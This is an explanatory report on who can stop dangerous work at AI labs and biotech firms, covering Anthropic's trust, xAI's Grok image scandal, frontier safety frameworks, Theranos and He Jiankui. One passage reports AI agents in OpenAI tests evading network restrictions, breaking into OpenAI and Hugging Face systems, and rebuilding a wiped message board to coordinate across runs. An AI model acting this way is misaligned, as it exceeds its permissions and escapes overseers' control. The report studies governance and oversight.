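Founders leave the group if they quit, die, sell too many shares or are removed for cause. The share's sunset clause takes effect once fewer than three remain, but successors count towards the three and a transition period follows, according to a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan. If departing founders can easily name successors, the share could long outlast the founders' careers.

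Once Class F ends, Class A holders would elect three directors by themselves. The trust would still elect four, because the Class T share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust would then run Anthropic.

#### What the trustees can do

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company did not think being a public benefit corporation was enough, because that legal form lets directors consider the public's interests but doesn't make them accountable to anyone who represents the public. The trust is meant to provide that accountability, and its trustees can remove the directors they elect.

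Anthropic's trustees have only indirect influence over a particular model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that they have no authority over daily management or strategy. A Wall Street Journal article, republished by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), says the trust can block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. Anthropic's charter before the offering required it to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. loops thinks the trustees would respond through their directors. Trustees who opposed a release would probably have to persuade those directors or replace them in time.

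The trust can also lose its majority when one of its board seats is vacant. One of its four directors resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three directors from the trust and three elected by shareholders. The charter let one of the shareholder-elected directors, chief executive Dario Amodei, break a tie.

#### How others can overrule the trust

The rules for overruling the trust have been hard to establish. The essay *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. But loops found no such power in the charter of September 2026. The charter let stockholders convert the trust's special share into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent, so loops inferred that any power to override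 the trust must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

Mowshowitz, who read the October filing closely, reports that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This probably explains why Anthropic created Class E shares, which give employees votes on a few matters but no money. If so, neither the founders nor Amodei can overrule the trust alone.

Requiring employees' support is a safeguard if staff side with the trust in a dispute over safety, but OpenAI's experience suggests they might not. In 2023, about nine in ten OpenAI employees backed their chief executive against the board. A similar alliance at Anthropic could lawfully overrule the trust without anyone having to threaten to resign.

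### The argument over self-appointed guardians

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School think critics of these structures have worried too much about weak directors and too little about powerful ones. In a paper summarised in Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026), they object that investors supply the money while people who chose one another decide how much profit to give up. If those people make a serious mistake, investors may have no way to correct it.

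Fried and Reiter's main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission and largely choose its own members. In 2021, the board announced that Ben & Jerry's would stop selling in territories under Israeli control. Several American state pension funds sold their Unilever shares in response, and Altiorem reports that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value in a very short period. Unilever then gave its Israeli licensee permanent rights to the business there, so the sales continued. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the board harmed investors and failed to achieve its aim. They see the same pattern in OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Altman, after which several prominent safety researchers left.

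The Ben & Jerry's dispute may explain only part of the fall in Unilever's share price, because Unilever also warned investors about rising costs in the week of the announcement. This makes the case weaker evidence. The OpenAI case can also support the opposite conclusion. Its directors gave way within days, which suggests they had too little power to carry out their decision.

Defenders can also reply that investors would punish the decisions that guardians exist to make, such as delaying a profitable model. Anthropic warned buyers in its draft filing that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests. Every chain of accountability has to end somewhere, and in an ordinary company it ends with shareholders, who do not answer to the public either. But shareholders lose money when they choose badly, while trustees with no financial stake lose only their reputation,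 so it matters more that someone else can replace them.

At Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, with advance notice to a committee of the company's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, which their fellow trustees can renew without limit. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trust is a "purpose trust", which serves a stated purpose instead of particular people, so there may be nobody with an obvious right to complain if trustees do the job badly.

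The trustees may not be fully independent of the company they oversee. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive. His move does not show that he was lenient as a trustee, but a rule against such moves would remove the doubt.

Fried and Reiter preferred Anthropic's design to OpenAI's because it had a "kill switch", their term for the power of a large enough majority of investors to end the trust's role. They accepted that this power also weakens the trustees. But their paper appeared before Anthropic's public filing. If founders and employees now hold the kill switch, investors may have lost the protection that Fried and Reiter valued, while the trustees could still be overruled.

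Weiss asks whether such structures change a lab's decisions and, if so, whether their drawbacks are acceptable. He doubts that they change decisions, because formal votes are only one source of power. Investors, suppliers and founders may control money, computing power or knowledge that the lab cannot do without. Google and Amazon have no general votes at Anthropic, but Zinner notes that contracts give suppliers rights over when the lab can draw financing and what happens if it misses a payment. He found no proof that any supplier had used these rights to pressure Anthropic.

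Weiss also separates directors who ignore a danger because of a conflict of interest from directors who fail to recognise it. Removing directors' financial stakes helps only with the first problem. Outside directors may know less than the founders about how a model works, so they may be worse at spotting its risks. Anthropic's current trustees include a former chair of the Federal Reserve, an astrophysicist, the head of a health charity and the head of a national security think tank. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' main job is to choose good directors, which requires less technical knowledge than assessing a model. But the directors whom loops attributes to the trust, including Reed Hastings of Netflix and Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis, are not AI safety specialists either.

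Weiss argues that unusual structures can scare off investors and slow useful innovation. Anthropic's offering is strong evidence that a leading lab with such a structure can still attract investors, since buyers paid almost $120 billion for shares that gave them little or no control. Weiss allows for such exceptions but expects ordinary AI start-ups to struggle much more with these drawbacks.

### Who can remove whom

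The table compares the power to remove directors and chief executives, leaving aside pressure such as a threat to resign or withhold money.

| Who holds the power | Whom they can remove | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|
| A sole founder with most of the votes | The directors and, through them, the managers | Nobody, while the founder keeps the votes |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | The three directors whom the trust does not elect | No outside shareholder, while Class F lasts |
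| Anthropic's trustees | The four directors they elect | Their fellow trustees, by not renewing their terms; founders and employees together can overrule the trust |
| The OpenAI Foundation's board | All of the company's directors | Their fellow board members |
| Investors in an ordinary start-up | The directors they appoint, and the founder if they control the board | Nobody, though the founder may find other investors |

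Anthropic's four trust-elected directors could in principle dismiss Amodei as chief executive. He would keep his vote in the founders' company and could try to persuade his co-founders and the staff to overrule the trust. SpaceX's charter prevents its directors from dismissing Musk as chief executive, so he would not need anyone else's support to keep the job.

A group of founders offers some protection that a sole founder does not, because Amodei needs three of the other six to agree before he can use the Class F vote. The strength of that protection depends on whether they ever disagree. The seven left OpenAI together in 2020 and 2021, and all of them were still at Anthropic when it went public. A founder who thought a model was too dangerous to release would need to persuade three of the other six to change the vote.

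## Who can stop dangerous work inside an AI lab

Dismissing a chief executive is a slow way to stop a dangerous model, because directors usually lose trust in a leader over months and a lab may have only days to decide about a release. A faster check is stop authority, the power to halt a training run, experiment or release and keep it halted.

### The five steps of a halt

To halt dangerous work, someone has to notice the danger and report it. Someone with enough authority then has to decide to stop the work, engineers have to carry out the decision, and it has to stay in force until the danger has passed. The table shows who normally acts at each step.

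| Step | Founder-controlled lab | Investor-backed lab | Nonprofit lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the danger | Safety staff, outside testers, users | Safety staff, outside testers, users, sometimes investors' experts | Safety staff, outside testers, users |
| Report it | Staff tell managers, who tell the founder | Staff tell managers, who tell the chief executive and the board | Staff tell managers, who tell the chief executive and the board |
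| Decide to stop | The founder | The chief executive or a majority of the board | The chief executive or a majority of the board |
| Carry out the decision | Engineers who answer to the founder | Engineers who answer to managers | Engineers who answer to managers |
| Keep the halt in place | The founder alone | The board, if the company can bear the lost revenue | The board, if staff and funders stay |

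Any lab, whoever owns it, can fail to notice a danger. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) got around network restrictions in OpenAI's internal training and security tests. They broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

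A manager may hold back a report of dangerous work if passing it on would hurt them. Staff at an investor-backed or nonprofit lab can try to reach a director instead, but in a founder-controlled lab, the founder can remove directors at will. Whistleblower laws can protect staff who raise a danger inside or outside the company, but they do not give staff the power to stop the work.

A founder can stop dangerous work fastest, but is judging their own project. A board can overrule a chief executive who wants to go ahead with a release, although directors who represent investors may want it too. A nonprofit's directors have a duty to its charitable purpose, but they often depend on the chief executive for information.

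Even a firm decision may be reversed or circumvented. OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in 2023 but took him back within five days because most of the staff threatened to leave. During the 2026 incident, OpenAI wiped a message board that its agents had been using to communicate across separate test runs, but the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting.

### Who decides under the labs' safety frameworks

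A lab could use its safety framework to settle in advance who makes the decision, but xAI has not done so. Under the framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June, the company will develop or release a model only if the risks are acceptable, but it does not name the person or committee who judges that. If leaving a system running would "materially and unjustifiably" raise a risk, xAI says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", which does not commit it to doing so. xAI also plans to designate "risk owners" to watch for incidents, without naming them or giving them the power to stop anything.

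Other labs are often vague too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) studied twelve frameworks and found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. It was not clear who made the final decision or held a veto. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk.

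The table compares xAI's June 2026 framework with the frameworks the other labs had in force in November 2025. Labs revise these documents often, so some details may have changed since.

| Lab | Who decides under the framework | Who could overrule the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Nobody named | Nobody, because Elon Musk controls SpaceX |
| Meta | A group of senior leaders | Nobody, because Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes |
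| Anthropic | The chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer" | The board, most of which the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group | The board and its safety committee |
| Google DeepMind | Internal review councils | The management of its parent company, Alphabet, whose two founders together control the votes |
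| DeepSeek | No published framework found | Nobody, because Liang Wenfeng controls the votes |

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI testing group METR, lists twelve published policies, none of them from DeepSeek. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares eight companies and lists frameworks for five, but none for DeepSeek.

For most of these labs, the answer in the last column is based on who controls the company, not on its framework. OpenAI has made a stronger written commitment. In October 2025, it promised the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its safety and security committee could halt a release even when the company's risk thresholds allowed it. The committee is part of the foundation's board, and Altman is not a member of the committee.

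At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer had to share their decision with the board and the trust before going ahead. In 2024, Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, one of its seven co-founders, as the responsible scaling officer. He has more standing to challenge Dario Amodei, the chief executive, than an ordinary manager would, but he also shares the founders' interest in the company's success.

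### Grok's sexualised images of real people

xAI's handling of Grok in late 2025 and early 2026 shows how a halt can fail when staff have already seen the danger. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, report for The Washington Post that safety teams at X, Musk's social network, repeatedly warned managers about its AI tools. They said users might make sexual images of children or celebrities. One person who worked on Grok's image generator often saw requests to "undress" someone from the spring of 2025 onwards, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90 per cent of them.

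These warnings did not lead to a halt. X's safety teams struggled to work out which xAI team to contact, and xAI's own AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. In *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*, Gold cites a source who said that some complaints about inappropriate content did reach Musk. Another source told Gold that, at a meeting Musk held shortly before the images spread, he "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image generator. Around that time, xAI's head of product safety and two other senior safety staff announced they were leaving.

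In December, xAI let anyone with an X account use its image-editing tools. By the end of the month, users were replying to photographs of real people, mostly women, and asking Grok to put them in bikinis or remove their clothes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) gives a more cautious figure of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

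xAI made its first significant cut on 8 January, when it limited the image tools to paying subscribers, according to BOL News' *Grok AI temporary restricted in Malaysia over explicit content* (2026). Critics objected that it was now charging for the abuse. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and California's attorney general began another into xAI.

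On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The Star's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026) reports that X also promised to stop users from creating such images, but only where they were illegal. Siddiqui and colleagues found that American users could still create them in the separate Grok app. In February, Reuters reporters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of real people even when told that the subjects had not consented, according to InternetUA's *Британська депутатка позивається до xAI Ілона Маска через дипфейки в Grok* (2026).

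Outside pressure seems to have produced the stronger restriction, since X announced it within four days of the first national block. Indonesia and Malaysia could deny the company access to their users, which it wanted. Malaysia restored access in late January. APSN (2026) reports that Indonesia followed, on conditions, after X committed in writing to prevent abuse. According to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026), SpaceX later warned investors that it could lose access to markets because of inquiries into such images, as had happened before.

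Regulators without the power to block Grok quickly have had less effect. On 3 February, Ofcom found that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, which left only X under investigation (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). That investigation was still open in October (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). A European Commission investigation was also still open in early December, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Vergnolle notes that X had not mentioned Grok in any of the three annual reports it had filed under European law on the risks of its service. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November.

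No board or committee at xAI is known to have intervened, and xAI's safety framework did not clearly require anyone to do so. The August 2025 version covered two main categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control over AI (xAI, 2025). Its replacement, dated 31 December, while the images were spreading, kept the same two (xAI, 2025). The June 2026 framework has four categories: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. None of them plainly covers sexual images, although xAI may add others.

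Musk said in January that he was not aware of any naked images of minors made by Grok. He also said that Grok would refuse illegal requests and that the company fixed any failure at once. Rankin (2026) reports in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* that, after the Virginia and Oregon lawsuits, Musk's AI company said it had tightened its protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse Grok. That account is hard to reconcile with the warnings from X's own staff and the gaps that reporters found in February.

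### Resignations, public letters and suppliers

Staff who lack the authority to stop a project can still refuse to work on it. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military, and some of them resigned. Google let the contract lapse. Its two founders controlled the shareholder vote at the time, so the employees changed a decision that outside shareholders could not have.

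The departures of three people from xAI in December 2025 had no such effect, and Grok's image tools reached all X users that month. A lab can replace three people much more easily than 3,000. Resignations can also make a lab more dangerous, because the people who leave over safety are often the ones most likely to notice the next problem. Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led xAI's research and safety work, left in February. A former employee quoted in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* said of the culture, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants". Former staff may be bitter, but several people gave similar accounts to different reporters. After the scandal, xAI did advertise new safety jobs.

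A resignation can also influence other labs. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused AI labs of "gambling with our lives". Days later, Amodei wrote that the industry must slow down and promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. Coxon's resignation may not have prompted this statement, and Amodei did not announce a halt at Anthropic.

Letters from outsiders have a weaker record. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking labs to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No major lab announced such a pause, and Musk, who had signed the letter, launched xAI that July.

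Suppliers of computing power could stop a lab much faster than its critics can. In January 2021, Amazon's cloud business cut off Parler, a social network where users had posted many calls for violence, and the site stayed offline for about a month. Parler had a rich backer, Rebekah Mercer, but could not immediately replace Amazon's servers. An AI lab that rents its computers would face the same problem. But xAI runs its own large data centres, so a chipmaker could refuse to sell it more chips but could not switch off the ones it has.

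Suppliers may also have little reason to intervene. A cloud company that cuts off a lab loses a large customer, and some suppliers own shares in the labs they serve. No supplier is widely known to have cut off a leading AI lab over the safety of its models. In 2023, Microsoft used its position at OpenAI to help reverse the board's decision to remove Sam Altman. App stores also had leverage over xAI. In January 2026, three American senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok, but both companies kept the apps, and Grok rose into the top ten free apps on Apple's store.

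### The case for a founder who can halt work at once

A founder with full control can stop a project in minutes, without winning a board vote or persuading investors to accept the loss. If the founder also pays the bills, a long delay does not threaten the next funding round. Musk's critics agree that he has this power. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who was the subject of sexualised Grok images, told the Post that Musk could end the abuse single-handedly but had refused. She was in a custody dispute with him at the time, but her claim about his power fits what is known of the company.

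There seems to be no well-documented case of a sole founder halting a dangerous AI project against the company's commercial interest. The nearest example may be from July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler in posts on X and xAI stopped it from posting text there for a few days. This shows how quickly a founder-controlled lab can act, but the harm had already happened, the posts were embarrassing the company, and the public record does not show whether Musk gave the order.

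The lack of known examples of founders stopping dangerous work is only weak evidence that they would not, because a founder who cancels a training run has no shareholders to tell and may want to keep the reason from competitors. But outsiders cannot credit founders for halts they never hear about, and the same secrecy would also hide a decision to ignore a warning.

### Testing the argument of "Who Can Say No?"

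Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people lose control of AI by giving it away, "one delegation at a time", until nobody is in a position to refuse. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop the work while stopping still helps. Those people must also answer for failing to act. They ask every lab who inside can say no, who outside checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it.

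An adequate account of who can stop dangerous work includes a named person, a date, a number that others can check, and a power to stop work that someone has used or tested. A lab can also meet the last requirement by admitting that the power is untested. xAI's June 2026 framework includes only the date. OpenAI's safety committee has a known membership and a written power to halt releases. To meet the standard, OpenAI would also have to publish how often the committee has challenged a decision and whether it has ever used or tested that power.

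The four requirements work less well for a founder-controlled lab. Musk could name himself as the person who can say no, give a date, count his decisions and point to the days when Grok stopped posting. That would formally answer who inside the lab can refuse, but the problem at such a lab is that only one person can. This is almost the opposite of the problem the paper diagnoses, so its question about outside checks is more revealing for founders.

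The paper's example of a rocket launch, which any one station can stop, helps explain why a second person matters. If three people judge independently, each has a 70 per cent chance of recognising a dangerous model, and any of them can stop its release, there is a 97.3 per cent chance that it will be stopped. False alarms also become more common. If each person would wrongly stop 10 per cent of safe models, the three together would stop 27.1 per cent. Three managers whom the founder chose and can dismiss are unlikely to judge independently, so adding them may do little to improve the chance of stopping a dangerous model.

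One proposal for an outside check is a supervisor who works inside the lab but draws a salary from a fund that several labs pay into. The supervisor could halt a short list of actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and would not report to the chief executive. This would fill a gap at a founder-controlled lab, because the founder could not dismiss the supervisor the way a controlling shareholder can dismiss a director. But the founder would first have to agree to the arrangement by contract. Its proponents accept that contracts will not bind unwilling labs and that lasting oversight will need legislation.

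Until then, they hope that customers and investors will reward labs with good answers. A hospital or bank has to defend its decisions, so it should prefer a supplier that can show who checked the model. The Grok case suggests otherwise, at least for consumers. Worldwide daily downloads of the app were 72 per cent higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same period of December, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. Investors did not insist on better answers either, since SpaceX sold a record amount of stock in June despite large pension funds' objections to Musk's control. Hospitals may be more careful than people downloading a free app, but a lab funded by its founder does not need to sell to them.

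The paper's evidence consists mainly of comparisons with older institutions, such as bank supervision and flight recorders, and it acknowledges that some of these failed. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and worried about the bank for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for the kind of decision review the paper recommends. The paper's first request, that labs publish who can stop which work, is easy enough for any founder to meet alone. It would at least show employees where to take a warning, which X's safety teams did not know in 2025.

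## Who can stop dangerous work in biotech

Anyone who wants to test a new drug on people in the United States first needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), no matter who owns the company or pays for the work. The FDA can refuse or later order a halt, and a founder with a voting majority cannot overturn its decision.

### How a clinical hold works

The company or researcher behind a trial, called the sponsor, sends the FDA an application describing the drug, the results of earlier tests and the plan for the trial. The sponsor may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends one already under way.

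According to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, the agency can stop a first-phase trial if volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, or if the doctors running it are not qualified. It can also stop a trial if the sponsor hasn't supplied the information needed to assess the risks, so it does not have to prove that a drug is dangerous.

The FDA normally tries to settle a problem with the sponsor before halting a trial, but it can skip this step when patients face an immediate and serious risk. A division director usually makes the decision and can deliver it by telephone. The sponsor then cannot enrol anyone new, and patients already in the trial must stop taking the drug unless the FDA decides that continuing is safer for them.

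The FDA has up to 30 days to explain a clinical hold in writing. Once the sponsor has answered every point, the agency has another 30 days to review the answers. The trial can resume only with the agency's permission. A sponsor who disagrees can ask for reconsideration, but the hold stays in force in the meantime.

In January 2000, the FDA halted all gene therapy trials in people at a University of Pennsylvania institute. The institute's director, James Wilson, had founded a company that helped fund the institute. Four months earlier, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger had died in one of its trials. The FDA found that researchers had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier patients, so the agency had missed a chance to act before Gelsinger died.

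### Ethics boards and laboratory certificates

Drug trials also need approval from an ethics board, called an institutional review board in the United States. The board must have at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. Under a regulation quoted in the FDA's *Mandatory IRB Reporting*, a board can suspend or end its approval if researchers break its requirements or a study has caused unexpected serious harm. It must promptly report the decision to the FDA, so a sponsor cannot easily keep it quiet.

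Ethics boards are less independent than the FDA because a sponsor can often choose a commercial board and pay its fees. In 2009, congressional investigators sent three such boards a plan to test a surgical gel that did not exist. Two rejected it, but the third, Coast IRB, approved it.

American rules on ethics review also leave a gap for founder-funded research. They cover research that the federal government funds and trials of products that the FDA regulates. A privately funded study that does not test an FDA-regulated product may not need an ethics board's approval under federal law.

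Laboratories that test patients' samples need a certificate from another agency, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). CMS can send inspectors and revoke the certificate, which makes further testing illegal.

### Theranos and Elizabeth Holmes's votes

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and promised to run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger. Investors including Rupert Murdoch and the Walton family put in more than $700 million. By 2014, the company was worth $9 billion on paper, according to KFF Health News' *CMS Bans Theranos Founder From Lab For 2 Years*.

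Holmes kept control through super-voting shares with 100 votes each. She owned about half of the equity, which gave her about 99 per cent of the votes. She could have kept a majority with just 1 per cent of the equity.

Theranos's directors had a better chance to remove Holmes in 2008, before those shares existed. John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter who later exposed the company, recounts in his book *Bad Blood* that two executives accused her of giving the board inflated sales forecasts. The directors decided to replace her as chief executive, but she talked them out of it in one meeting. Both executives soon lost their jobs.

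Holmes received her 100-vote shares in 2013. George Shultz, a former secretary of state who sat on the board, later testified that the directors never took votes because Holmes would do whatever she had decided.

Holmes's votes only partly explain the board's failure. The directors could still have asked an independent laboratory to check the machines, or resigned publicly. Most of them came from politics, diplomacy or the armed forces, and few could have judged a blood test. Shultz's grandson Tyler, who worked at Theranos, told him that the results were unreliable, but Shultz believed Holmes.

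#### Employees, reporters and inspectors

Tyler Shultz, a Theranos employee, complained to New York State's laboratory regulators under a false name in 2014 and then resigned. Erika Cheung, a former colleague, wrote to the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services in September 2015, and federal inspectors visited Theranos's laboratory in Newark, California, that month. John Carreyrou published his first article about the company in the Wall Street Journal in October, drawing on accounts from former employees whom Theranos's lawyers had tried to silence.

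The inspectors found problems that put patients in "immediate jeopardy". In March 2016, CMS proposed sanctions in a letter to the laboratory's director and to Holmes and the company's president, Ramesh Balwani, as owners (CMS, 2016). CMS imposed the sanctions in July. According to Theranos, they included a fine and the loss of the laboratory's certificate, which would bar its owners and operators from running any laboratory for at least two years. FDAnews' *CMS Imposes Sanctions on Theranos* reports that the ban would also have closed the company's other laboratory, in Arizona.

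Theranos gave notice of an appeal in August, according to Fortune (2016), but shut its laboratories in October. It settled with CMS in April 2017 by agreeing to stay out of laboratory testing for two years, and CMS withdrew the revocation. Holmes kept her votes throughout but could not use them to reopen the laboratories.

The sanctions came late for patients, because Theranos had begun selling tests in Walgreens pharmacies in September 2013. According to Advisory Board (2018), the FDA told Theranos in 2013 and 2014 that its portable analysers needed approval, while Holmes told investors that they did not. But the FDA rarely enforced its rules against tests that a laboratory had designed for its own use, and Theranos took advantage of this.

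#### The 2018 securities settlement

Holmes lost her voting control in March 2018, when she settled fraud charges with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American regulator that protects investors. She agreed to convert her super-voting shares to ordinary ones, return 18.9 million shares, pay $500,000, and not serve as a director or officer of a public company for ten years.

ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Charges Theranos, CEO and Former President With Fraud* (2018) quotes an SEC official who stressed that fraud law also applies to private companies. However, that law protects people who buy shares. In January 2022, a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges about patients.

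If Elizabeth Holmes had funded Theranos herself, the SEC could not have charged her with defrauding investors, because there would have been none. CMS could still have closed her laboratories, because it regulates laboratories that test samples from patients.

### He Jiankui and the gene-edited babies

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Chinese guidelines had forbidden such pregnancies since 2003. The work went ahead because nobody with the power to stop it knew about it in time.

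The source of He Jiankui's funding remains disputed. Investigators in Guangdong province concluded in January 2019 that he had raised the money himself. He told a scientific meeting in Hong Kong that he had paid the couples' medical costs and that his university start-up funds had covered some of the gene sequencing. The health news site STAT later reported that project documents named three public funding sources, including China's science ministry and his university. Provincial officials had a reason to play down any public funding, but the documents do not prove that the funders they named knew what the money was for.

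One of He Jiankui's companies, Direct Genomics, had raised about 218 million yuan from investors earlier in 2018, though it is not clear that any of the money went to the experiment. He had been on unpaid leave from his university since February, which made it easier to work without the university noticing.

#### How the experiment got past ethics review

The investigators concluded that He Jiankui had used a forged ethics certificate. It carried the name of a private hospital in Shenzhen, which said its ethics committee had never met to discuss the project and the signatures were probably fake. The men in the couples had HIV, which disqualified them from fertility treatment in China, so He Jiankui's team had other people take the blood tests in their place.

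In He Jiankui's case, a forged certificate replaced the only review of the trial plan before a pregnancy began. An FDA-style system might have caught this, because the agency reads the plan itself instead of relying on a certificate. He entered the trial in a public Chinese registry only on 8 November 2018, months after the pregnancy had begun. The reporter Antonio Regalado found the entry and broke the story in MIT Technology Review on 25 November.

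#### Who knew beforehand

Several scientists outside China knew much earlier. Michael Deem of Rice University, who had supervised He Jiankui's doctorate, told the Associated Press that he was present when couples gave their consent. Matthew Porteus of Stanford heard of the plan in February 2018 and said he tried to talk He Jiankui out of it. In April, He Jiankui told the Nobel laureate Craig Mello about a pregnancy. Mello objected but remained an adviser to Direct Genomics for months.

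None of the American scientists who knew of He Jiankui's plan to create gene-edited babies is known to have warned the Chinese authorities. Some believed that he had ethics approval, and a scientist in California had no obvious authority to contact about an experiment in Shenzhen. In 2020, a commission set up by the American national academies and Britain's Royal Society recommended an international body to receive such warnings.

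A Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019 and fined him 3 million yuan. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) notes that the charge was illegal medical practice because China had no specific crime of making a gene-edited baby. China added one in 2021. The sentence may deter others, but three children had already been born with edited genes that they could pass on.

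### Embryo-editing companies since 2025

Technology founders have since begun to fund similar work openly. The best-funded company is Preventive, a public benefit corporation in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reports that it has raised $30 million from investors including Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Oliver Mulherin, the husband of OpenAI's Sam Altman. Some accounts also name Altman as a backer, but the Center for Genetics and Society's *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* describes his support as coming through Mulherin. These investors did not found Preventive, so it is closer to an investor-backed company than to a founder-financed lab.

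Preventive says it aims to find out whether embryo editing can be safe. But a Wall Street Journal report, reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society as *Genetically engineered babies are banned*, said executives had privately mentioned a couple with a genetic disease who were interested in taking part.

The entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced a rival, later called Manhattan Genomics, in August 2025. It closed in March 2026 over what she called "co-founder conflict", and she started another company, Origin Genomics. By September, Origin was testing its technology on cells, according to *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026).

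The market for editing embryos to prevent inherited disease looks tiny, because most at-risk couples can already use fertility treatment and choose an unaffected embryo. Undark cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve parents who would pass one of 19 inherited disorders to every embryo. A company would struggle to repay investors from so few customers. It would need wider uses, such as making children taller or more intelligent, or backers willing to lose their money.

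#### What American law forbids

The main legal barrier to trials of embryos with heritable edits is a rider, a provision that Congress attaches to the FDA's annual budget. *The FDA is Prohibited From Going Germline* (Cohen and Adashi, 2016) traces it to a law signed in December 2015, which barred the agency from spending money to review such trials.

Under the version that the U.S. Congress passed for fiscal 2026, any such application "shall be deemed to have not been received". The 30-day wait therefore never begins, so the trial cannot lawfully start.

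Congress has to keep renewing the rider. In 2019, a House subcommittee chairman left it out of his draft bill, then agreed to put it back, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019). *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the House kept it in the fiscal 2027 bill it passed in June 2026. The stopgap text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act 2027* would extend funding on the old terms only until 11 December 2026.

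If the rider lapsed, a company would still need the FDA's permission, and the agency could impose a clinical hold. Scientific American reports that scientists who want to drop the rider make this point, arguing that the FDA could then judge each proposal on its evidence. Robert Aderholt, the congressman who introduced the rider, replied that embryo editing had "too many unknowns". The FDA can already refuse a trial on that ground, but a refusal from Congress is harder for a company to overturn by lobbying in private.

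#### Ways around the rider

The rider does not stop American companies from editing embryos that nobody implants. A separate provision bars federal money for research that harms or destroys embryos, so private backers pay for most of it. This means taxpayers don't fund work that many of them oppose, but the government also can't use grants to set conditions on that work.

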